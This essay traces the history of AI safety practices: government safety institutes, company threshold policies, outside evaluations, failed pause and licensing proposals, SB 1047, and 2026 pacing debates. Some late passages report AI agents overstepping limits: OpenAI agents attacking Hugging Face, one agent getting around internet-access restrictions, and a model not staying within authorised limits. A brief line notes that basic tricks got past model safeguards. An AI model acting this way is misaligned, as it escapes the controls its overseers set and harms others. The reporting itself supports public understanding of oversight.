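They also collected three criticisms. First, some critics thought the institutes' work too narrow because it left out bias and fairness and relied on testing models in isolation, while others thought any focus on safety would hurt innovation. Second, the institutes might duplicate the work of existing standards bodies and of international forums with many more members. The first institutes all belonged to rich countries, and China preferred to work through the United Nations. Third, the institutes depended on companies to grant access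 to models voluntarily, which might make officials reluctant to criticize those companies and weaken the appetite for real regulation. TIME's account of the weights supports this last criticism, because officials concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than deeper access.

Despite their shared features, the three institutes differed a good deal. By autumn 2024 only Britain's had published substantial evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, about a dozen staff and a $10 million budget, roughly a tenth of Britain's. Japan's institute had said it would not do its own research and development, and expected to draw on other countries' tests.

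### Copying the name and copying the work

Here is how six governments' bodies compared with the British one in 2024, drawing mostly on Araujo and colleagues.

| Government | Body | What it shared with Britain's | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST | Name, plans to test models, no regulatory powers | Small budget; more work on standards |
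| Japan | AI Safety Institute, inside an agency for promoting information technology | Name, no regulatory powers | No research and development of its own |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | The role of a safety institute, including at international meetings | An existing research center with a new title |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, with C$50 million promised in April | Name, plans to evaluate models | Had published almost nothing by August |
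| France | AI Evaluation Center | Evaluation | National policy put innovation ahead of safety |
| European Union | AI Office | Evaluation of general-purpose models, a place among the institutes | A regulator that enforces the AI Act |

Araujo and colleagues did not study why the institutes spread, though they judged that the British process had "heavily influenced" the first three. The US government took the British name within a week of hearing it, which looks like imitation, and TIME counts the United States, Singapore and Japan as imitators. But Biden had ordered NIST on 30 October to develop testing guidelines, and NIST's long experience of writing standards shaped the American institute more than anything in London did. Without Bletchley, the United States would probably have had a similar program under a different name.

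Shared staff mattered too. Christiano advised the British taskforce in 2023 and joined the American institute's leadership in 2024. In London, Hogarth announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, would be a research director. These staff ties probably explain why the American and British testers used similar methods and could evaluate models together. They explain much less about Japan and Singapore, because those governments placed the work in existing agencies.

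Diplomacy also put mild pressure on governments to set up institutes. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, and a government that wanted to join needed a body to represent it. Canada had announced a partnership with the British institute on 20 May, and Singapore gave its Digital Trust Centre the title of safety institute on 22 May. The EU is the clearest case of independent invention. It began designing its rules and institutions in 2021, before any safety institute existed, and later found that part of its new regulator matched what other governments were setting up.

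British officials energetically encouraged the spread of safety institutes, but they seem to have planned a center and then adapted when other governments wanted their own. At the launch, ministers presented the institute as a global hub that other countries would cooperate with. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* lists the governments that welcomed it, including Japan and Canada, and its first two partners, the United States and Singapore. All four countries soon had their own institutes. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wanted "a network of AI Safety Institutes". But the report is dated 20 May 2024, the eve of the Seoul agreement, when diplomats must have already drafted most of the agreement, so it is weak evidence that Britain had planned a network from the start.

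Later institutes followed the original model less closely. South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November 2024, the same month the network held its first meeting, in San Francisco. In January 2025, India announced one that would work through a group of universities and other partners, and France linked several existing agencies in a national institute for AI evaluation and security without creating a new legal body. A Chinese network of safety organizations had launched in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement or of projects that its members would not have done anyway. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called the British institute the only well-resourced one. Many governments had set up a body with the same or a similar name, but few could test a leading company's newest model.

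### New names and new governments

The word "safety" had lost favor by early 2025. France held the next summit in Paris that February and called it the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. Three days later, on 14 February, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

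The change dropped some of the institute's original aims, since the founding paper had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the harms to test for. But work on weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards and loss of control continued under the new name with most of the same staff. Kyle's party, Labour, had replaced Sunak's government in July 2024 and cared most about economic growth. It asked Clifford to lead its plan for using AI to achieve that. The plan revived the taskforce's original purpose of April 2023, so the institute did not have to pursue it.

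The American institute changed more. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release, and it tested some of them jointly with the British institute. But Congress hadn't passed a law establishing it, and its mandate came from the Biden administration. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and said that regulation in the name of security had held innovators back.

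CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also took on two new jobs, assessing foreign rivals' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that burdened American companies. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI's testers may well have used the same methods they would have used a year earlier, but the government had changed the purpose of the testing.

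The British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, with different consequences. The British institute had a large budget, a big technical team, and two years of relationships with companies, all of which the incoming government wanted. The American institute was small and closely associated with the previous president. Its lack of regulatory powers, which Araujo and colleagues had counted as an advantage, also made it easier to redirect, because no statute defined its purpose.

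The international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name describes what its members can still agree to do together, chiefly sharing methods and running joint evaluations, but leaves open what the tests are for.

### Late 2026

The British institute, UK AISI, still tests leading models before release. It reports more than £15 million in research grants, and its director is now de Zoete, who helped set it up from Downing Street. Its published results go back to May 2024, when it found that even basic tricks could get past the safeguards of the models it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gathered two years of results, found that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from about a tenth to about half. UK AISI wrote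 that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that many results were too sensitive to publish.

In the United States, attention moved to a new "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. An order in September had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allowed, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

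The Super Intelligence Force has little in common with an AI safety institute. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes it as a coordinating body rather than a research laboratory, and Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator. He has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter also calls for a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and for proposals to improve its response under existing powers. This could be useful after the year's accidents. But Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and the government can coordinate a race to build AI without testing any models.

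### How much of this did anyone intend?

Nobody in the British government appears to have written down a plan for a testing institute before May 2023. From June onward, Sunak, Hogarth and their advisers intended the government to test models, and they said so before it was able to. The institute was a deliberate strategy on their part, but they adopted it about two months after the creation of the taskforce that carried it out. Researchers from the safety field supplied advice and many of the staff. Without them, Britain would still have had a taskforce, and perhaps a summit, but the taskforce would probably have spent more of its money on what the April announcement had promised.

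Other governments adopted the institute mostly by imitation, helped by summits that rewarded having one and by a few people who worked in more than one capital. Across countries this was a consensus strategy with an energetic promoter, but the agreement was shallow. Some governments copied the testing, others took little more than the name or a seat in the network, and several wanted an institute for purposes that Hogarth would not have chosen.

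The institutes spread to about ten governments within two years, faster than any regulator could have. They have persisted unevenly, best in Britain, where the work continued under a new name and a new government. Their effect on companies is less certain. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, and companies that had never let a government examine an unreleased model now do so routinely. But TIME found no proof at that point that the tests had made any system safer, partly because the institute often did not disclose its findings or whether the company had acted on them.

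## Was there a plan behind the pattern after all?

Studying the four practices separately could hide a plan that covered several of them. In early 2026, two people who had been close to the main organizations wrote that there had been such a plan. One had helped carry it out, and the other had opposed it.

### The plan as an insider remembered it

*Have we already lost?* is a series of short essays from April 2026, apparently by Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR. It opens with the plan for surviving advanced AI as the writer understood it in mid-2024.

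The first step was to gain time, preferably through conditional promises by companies, such as threshold policies, and red lines set by governments. A fallback that few people liked was for one careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals and use the lead to work on safety. The next step was to build AI systems that could do useful research without being too dangerous, and to find ways of aligning them with people's aims or at least controlling them. These methods could be improvised, because they only had to work on models able to double or triple researchers' productivity, not on a superintelligent system. Finally, people would use the extra labor and the time gained to solve the remaining technical and political problems. This last step got the least attention, and many people hoped to work it out as they went.

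The plan's supporters thought that nobody could halt AI development in the near future and that human researchers would not solve the technical problems in time without AI's help. They therefore invested in Anthropic, which could do research, pioneer voluntary commitments and give them some influence over the industry. They encouraged talented people to work on evaluations, which would persuade politicians of the danger and show companies when their promises applied. They also developed ways to align or control existing models, and they outlined research too hard for people, such as working out in detail what happens inside a model, hoping that AI systems could do it later.

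The writer thought the community had largely done these things. The second essay lists the disappointments that followed, including weaker company policies and ambitious research that mostly had not paid off, but a strategy that people planned and carried out was deliberate even if it failed. The essays are a participant's testimony that company safety research, outside evaluation and threshold policies were planned as parts of one strategy.

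### One choice and 60 percent

Habryka, the critic who argued with Barnes and Karnofsky about METR's history, had given a similar account that February. He said the field had to choose around early 2023 what to ask of governments and companies. Some people, including Habryka, wanted to tell policymakers that AI progress was already too fast and that they should slow it directly, for example by limiting the computing power companies could use to train a model. Others thought policymakers were not ready to hear this and preferred if-then commitments. Habryka called this choice the one that most affected where people in AI safety worked, and estimated that around 60 percent of talent and funding went into the commitments and the evaluations behind them.

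That number is a guess, and his own later remarks reduce it. He seems to have left the AI companies out of it. He also believed that almost half of the field's safety talent worked at Anthropic, and at first he said that most safety work there was organized around the threshold policy. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that this did not sound remotely right. Habryka then lowered his estimate to 15 to 20 percent of the work at the company. If half the field was at Anthropic and his figures are right for each half, the conditional plan accounted for roughly 40 percent of the whole:

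(0.5 × 60%) + (0.5 × 17.5%) ≈ 39%

This is still a great deal for one idea, but it is not most of the field.

"Decision" is also a strong word for what Habryka described. He wrote that different people went different ways and that evaluation became the most popular and prestigious thing to work on, but he didn't mention anyone assigning people to it. When people in an uncertain field take the jobs their peers admire, they are copying one another, and many such choices can look like one decision afterwards. But in a small field, a few funders and well-known researchers can create a lot of that prestige.

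### Who paid, and who moved

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were in the best position to steer the field. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that about a decade ago they gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Their foundation's main adviser on grants, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then arranged the 2017 grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz invested his own money in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and by November 2025 his stake was worth an estimated $500 million. By then the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna said they also wanted to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

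One couple's fortune had backed two of the leading AI developers and, through Open Philanthropy's early grants to ARC and Apollo, the first two organizations set up to test their models for signs of catastrophic risk. But the largest share of the more than $4 billion the couple had given away by late 2025 had gone to global health rather than AI.

People, like money, moved from funders to AI safety organizations. Karnofsky had roles at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, ARC Evals and Anthropic. METR's staff in early 2026 included Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy since at least 2018, and Jasmine Dhaliwal, formerly Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. Two other staff members had come from other funders, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund. These connections would have been very useful to anyone who wanted to carry out a plan across several organizations.

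Grantmakers' descriptions of their own work suggest something looser. Chan, calling himself a "newbie fund manager", wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he would like to fund work that bought time for alignment research. He had already funded some through Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round, so the comment probably dates from about then. It is good evidence that at least one grantmaker was using the idea of buying time to guide grants before 2024. But Chan added that his fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, did little to seek out projects and depended on applications.

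Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another large donor besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) also names him as a funder of research into whether AI could threaten humanity. Tallinn founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on individual recommenders. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) describes having been one three times. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications. By 2025 there were more good ones than the recommenders could support, and he had no time to investigate them all seriously, so he relied heavily on heuristics. His guide recommends groups whose work ranges from policy research to abstract mathematics. Recommenders in a hurry probably favor applicants whose reputations they already know, which could make grants look coordinated even when they aren't.

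Open Philanthropy did more than choose among applications. It also held a seat on OpenAI's board. Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz often try to shape what OpenAI and Anthropic do, through research, policy advocacy and lobbying. Even so, this fits an umbrella strategy better than a detailed plan, because the donors knew which dangers they wanted to reduce and paid a range of people to work out how.

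### The accusation of a cartel

By autumn 2026 the field's political opponents were making a much stronger claim. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations pushing for tougher AI regulation. The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, used the word "cartel".

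The most detailed version of this claim is *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published by The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. On 28 July 2026, a week after the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. The Stanford Review links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through an old forum account, a conference talk, previous jobs and political donations. It links Encode AI to the movement through its funders, including Tallinn's fund.

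Most of this evidence shows that people knew one another or had the same donors. Somebody clearly organized the letter, since 1,300 people signed the same text within a week, but the organizers could not have planned the attack that prompted it. They could have made quick use of the attack without any earlier plan. The campaign also took place years after the four practices had begun, so even clear proof of coordination in July 2026 would do little to explain how those practices arose.

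Campaign finance offers better evidence of a network. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on election advertising. Public First Action's only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it went toward influencing federal elections. Six people, including Jan Leike, had given to the super PACs directly. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes Washington's AI safety groups as a handful of organizations dominated by one narrow strand of tactical thinking. But he also thinks they have every incentive to guard their turf, which presumably would not be the case if they were closely coordinated.

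Some people explain the events of 2026 without a coordinator. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi describes how each person who speaks out makes it easier for others who already agree to speak out too. He mentions an engineer who resigned from Google because he thought AI was progressing too fast, and members of Congress who dropped in on a meeting with a prominent critic of AI development to ask how much time was left. He also argues that AI companies discourage employees from discussing extinction, which they would hardly do if the warnings were marketing. This fairly answers the charge that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't rule out coordination, because a cascade can start with an organized push. As a recommender for Tallinn's fund, thezvi is also part of the network in question.

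Effective altruists told AFP that their movement has no leader. AFP describes the Centre for Effective Altruism, headed by Zachary Robinson, as supporting the movement without directing it. The movement as a whole probably is leaderless, but a smaller group within it could still have had a plan.

### One circle's plan

Readers of the April essays objected that the writer had mistaken part of the field for the whole. One called the three steps "the Constellation Plan", after a center in Berkeley, California, where several AI safety organizations have worked. That reader also pointed out that Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, had put much of its effort into making sure people could pursue other plans too.

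People had said similar things to Habryka in February. One participant said that many researchers, including those at Redwood Research, were studying misalignment and how to reduce it, not threshold policies. Karnofsky thought most people in AI safety worked on neither evaluations nor conditional commitments. Habryka agreed that others had kept doing different things, but he saw few places outside the companies where people worked on misalignment.

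Some organizations openly rejected the conditional approach. The Future of Life Institute, despite its early grant from Tuna and Moskovitz, organized a letter in March 2023 calling for an immediate six-month pause in training the most powerful models. ControlAI, a campaign group, lobbied lawmakers directly. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that it briefed more than 150 of them in Britain in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation. He recalls that some people had advised the group to focus on current issues instead. This advice suggests that the field had a conventional view of how to approach politicians, though nobody could make ControlAI follow it.

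These objections show that the plan's reach was limited, but it was still important. People in the Constellation circle held senior jobs at, or advised, the leading evaluator, the largest funder, and the company that published the first threshold policy. A plan they shared would therefore have influenced the field far more than one from a group of the same size elsewhere.

### Which came first?

Another reply to the insider's account is that people wrote the plan down only after the practices existed. The dates mostly support this for the plan as a whole, but less so for its parts.

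| Written | Document | Part of the plan it contains | Practices already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, before the blueprint | ARC Evals' homepage | A rough conditional commitment tied to tests for replication | Company safety teams; ARC Evals' own tests |
| July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement of Superalignment | Using AI systems to do alignment research | The same, and Britain's taskforce |
| September 2023 | METR's blueprint | Conditional commitments in detail, leading to regulation | The same, and Anthropic's week-old policy |
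| April 2026 | *Have we already lost?* | All three steps, as the writer understood them in mid-2024 | All four |

All four practices existed by mid-2024, so a plan formed then could not have started any of them. At most, it gave their supporters a reason to keep going and to see the practices as parts of one effort. The insider's list of investments omits government safety institutes, but in its third essay, *Have we already lost?* counts the survival of those institutes and of company safety teams among the reasons for optimism. This reads more like good news about the plan's circumstances than a report on its progress.

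The writer also gets a date wrong. The second essay says that Anthropic pioneered threshold policies with METR "back in 2024", a year too late, although the writer had worked on the blueprint. The writer says the series was "written very quickly", and the argument doesn't depend on the year. But the mistake is a reason to trust documents from the time first when the order of events is in dispute.

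Those documents also contain evidence for a plan. In essays published in 2022, Karnofsky imagined a careful AI company and an international monitoring agency working to get through the most dangerous period, partly by using AI systems for safety work. He wrote these as scenarios rather than instructions, and the agency he imagined was much more powerful than any of today's safety institutes. Still, Karnofsky headed the field's largest funder, and he had put many of the plan's ideas in print before any company had a threshold policy or any government had a safety institute. The 2024 version may have been the latest draft of something that people in the circle had been discussing for two years.

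### The two stories about Honda

Management scholars have long argued over a similar problem. Honda began selling motorcycles in the United States in 1959 and dominated the market within a few years. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, explained this in a 1975 report for the British government, which wanted to know why British motorcycle makers were failing. According to the report, Japanese manufacturers had lowered the cost of each motorcycle by making small models in enormous numbers for their home market. They could then sell these cheaply to Americans who had never ridden before, and move up to bigger models later. Business schools taught Honda's success as a triumph of strategy.

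Richard Pascale, a management scholar, interviewed six of the Honda executives who had run the American venture and published their story in 1984. They told him they had no real strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something in America. The Japanese finance ministry let them take only a little money out of the country. They had expected to do best with larger motorcycles, but Americans rode these farther and faster than the Japanese did, and the machines leaked oil and broke down. The executives were running errands around Los Angeles on Honda's 50cc Super Cub. People noticed it, and a buyer from the department store Sears telephoned. Honda had held back the Super Cub for fear of spoiling its image with serious motorcyclists, but started selling it when the larger machines ran into trouble.

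Mintzberg took Pascale's interviews as a model case of emergent strategy. Michael Goold, who had helped write the consultants' report, answered that its purpose was to help British managers decide what to do next. He argued that they needed to know why Honda's position was so strong and had little use for how Honda had stumbled into it.

Both accounts can be true. By 1959 Honda was already the largest motorcycle manufacturer in Japan and was investing heavily in a factory for the Super Cub. It had built that capacity on purpose. Without it, Honda could not have supplied so many cheap machines, and the call from Sears would have been worth little. But nobody at Honda had planned to enter the American market with the Super Cub.

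The consultants knew the outcome and looked for the reasoning that would have led to it, which made accidents hard to see. The executives Pascale interviewed may have been too modest. They were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and muddling through makes a better story than building a factory. People also tend to forget advantages they took for granted at the time.

People in the AI safety field have made both mistakes. The 2024 plan is tidy, although an insider wrote it. A single plan is useful to a community asking what went wrong, because the community can then draw a single lesson. Habryka had also opposed the conditional approach from the start, so he has some reason to exaggerate its reach. Barnes, by contrast, remembers METR's purpose as a steady effort to keep the world from being surprised, and Karnofsky recalls three goals for threshold policies, none of them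 a pause. Both recollections make the early intentions sound less ambitious than some of the 2023 documents do. People now accused of running a cartel have an extra reason to play down how much they coordinated. Letters, drafts and grant memos from 2022 and 2023 would help settle the matter, but most of them are private.

By 2022, a few donors and researchers had deliberately built up money, trained staff and shared beliefs about AI risk, the safety field's equivalent of Honda's factory. What followed often surprised them. Sunak took an interest in the risks, and a chart that METR had made to forecast danger became popular with investors. Without Open Philanthropy and its grantees, British officials would have had fewer experts to consult, but nobody at Open Philanthropy had planned for those consultations.

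### Practice, network and field

The 2024 plan came too late to change the conclusions about the individual practices. Threshold policies still come closest to a deliberate strategy across organizations, and safety institutes are furthest from one.

The network of people around Open Philanthropy, METR and Anthropic has the best claim to having had a plan, and the evidence is strong enough to say it did. From about 2022 they broadly agreed that outsiders should test models for catastrophic dangers, and by 2023 many of them also wanted companies to promise in advance how they would respond. They moved money and people accordingly. Because they shared these beliefs and acted on them without orders, Mintzberg and Waters would probably call this an ideological strategy, with Open Philanthropy running an umbrella strategy over part of it. It was never a planned strategy in their strict sense, because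 nobody in the network controlled all the budgets or could make Anthropic keep its promise to pause.

Consensus strategy remains the best description of the field as a whole, with an imposed strategy where companies now have legal duties. Meta, Irregular, the Japanese government and the companies that signed in Seoul were not carrying out the network's plan, though several of them borrowed from it. The network looks something like the enclave in an unconnected strategy, though an enclave is normally on the edge of an organization, and the network had much of the field's money and many of its best-known researchers.

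## Which moves were tried and did not take hold?

The network's plan had competitors. Between March 2023 and September 2024, people in and around the field proposed at least five other ways to make AI companies slow down or answer for the harm they cause. None became what its supporters intended. A history that left them out would make the four surviving practices look more inevitable than they were. (OpenAI's Superalignment team and Anthropic's promise to pause failed differently, because a company had at least adopted each of them before dropping it.)

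### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk also signed, and announced xAI four months later.

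No company stopped, and no government ordered one to. A company that stopped alone would have given its rivals six months to catch up, and the institute had no way to make them all stop at once.

The letter also lacked support among the safety researchers closest to the companies. That autumn, when only Anthropic had a threshold policy, Hubinger (2023) argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause advocates were not asking for anything a company or government could enact. He thought that anyone who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to get that condition written into threshold policies. He also expected companies and governments to give up future profits more readily than present ones, and so to accept strict rules that would apply only to later models.

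Hubinger had helped draft Anthropic's policy. His criticism is only partly fair, because the letter did specify a ceiling and a duration, but the six-month pause would have ended whether or not anyone had made the models safer.

One reader answered that groups like ARC Evals and Anthropic influenced the odds of a moratorium, and made one less likely by calling it unrealistic. Another feared that companies would reinterpret their commitments once these began to hurt, and press ahead. Anthropic came close to doing that when it withdrew its promise in 2026. Hubinger's point about future profits helps explain why, since the promise cost Anthropic little in 2023 but would have cost it a great deal by 2026.

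Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause, but he backed threshold policies as a good compromise with people who held different views. When a critic objected that this was a compromise only with people less worried than he was, Karnofsky replied that he had meant those people, because compromising with them was the most likely way to make progress. So the letter's potential allies at Open Philanthropy and ARC Evals put their influence behind threshold policies instead.

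Whether a pause in 2023 would have done much good is disputed. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea had "made little sense" at the time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and that studying them for alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By then, Karnofsky had reached a similar view in hindsight. Even Habryka, who favored slowing AI directly, doubted that a short pause would have been useful in itself. He would have supported one because he thought it would have made later pauses easier to arrange, which nobody can now test.

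### Licenses and limits on computing power

In May 2023 Altman suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of developers who broke its safety standards. That September two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, included a licensing body in their outline for an AI law, but Congress never passed a licensing law. Critics said that licenses would protect the companies already in the lead. By May 2025 Altman had dropped the idea and told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Habryka counted licensing among the direct measures he had in mind, but he too guessed that most versions would backfire.

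In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first people to write at length about AI risk, called in TIME for a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. He wanted governments to lower the limit over the years. Before a model is trained, regulators can estimate how much computing power it will take but not what abilities it will have.

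Governments adopted thresholds for training compute that trigger reporting and other duties, but they did not cap the size of training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties but no cap. Karnofsky said in early 2026 that he had seen such thresholds used to trigger reporting, but almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs.

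The main objection to a limit is that Chinese developers would overtake American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) disputes this. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Each step up in capability also takes several times more computing power than the last, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. The article concludes that under such limits the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. Although these are estimates of something that has never happened, the objection was weaker than many politicians assumed.

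### Pausing together

Two researchers at GovAI proposed a way around the problem of stopping alone. In September 2023, four days after METR's blueprint appeared, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders such as ARC Evals, test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models, and stops publishing related research.
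3. The other developers are told, and they do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers analyze the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Unlike the open letter, this proposal would have companies pause only after a test had found a problem. Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, in which companies would pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, share one auditor who would notify them all, or be required by law to pause.

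Experts seemed to like the principle. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent agreed that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. But no group of developers adopted the scheme. Alaga and Schuett had already identified two of the reasons. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, although a shared auditor might reduce that risk. The scheme also needed a definition of failing the tests, which they called one of its most important and most difficult parts and left for later work. Anthropic later got stuck on the same question with its own thresholds.

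### SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, came closest to succeeding. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. Its sponsors included Encode, which later helped organize the 2026 employees' letter, and the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. If a developer broke these rules and a disaster followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

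In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned oversight agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. The industry's opposition presumably influenced his decision too.

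Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the parts of the earlier bill that large developers were already carrying out (published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections) but left out the annual audits and the liability for disasters.

### "Pacing" in 2026

The idea of slowing down returned in July 2026, with many of its new supporters inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter that The Stanford Review called part of a campaign for a slowdown, asked only for the means to slow down later, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". They included Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman,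 the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the means without waiting for the government.

Amodei used the letter's phrase in his September essay. He gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could cause catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

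Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Two days later, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were less united. Amodei also conceded that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult for companies without government support. Alaga and Schuett had warned of this in 2023, and nobody had solved it since.

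### OpenAI stops work

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused a second time, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. About a week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

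These pauses were more than anyone had obtained from OpenAI by asking. But OpenAI was responding to its own accidents, and it decided when the pauses began and on what terms they would end. In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Coordinated pausing was meant to address these problems, since the other developers would have been notified and stopped similar work.

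### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the findings and see that problems are fixed.

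The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

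The accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside evaluators and safety staff. It may matter more for Meta and xAI, whose safety teams are small. It sets no capability thresholds and does not limit the pace of development, although some of its signatories had endorsed a slower pace 17 days earlier.

### What was left by December

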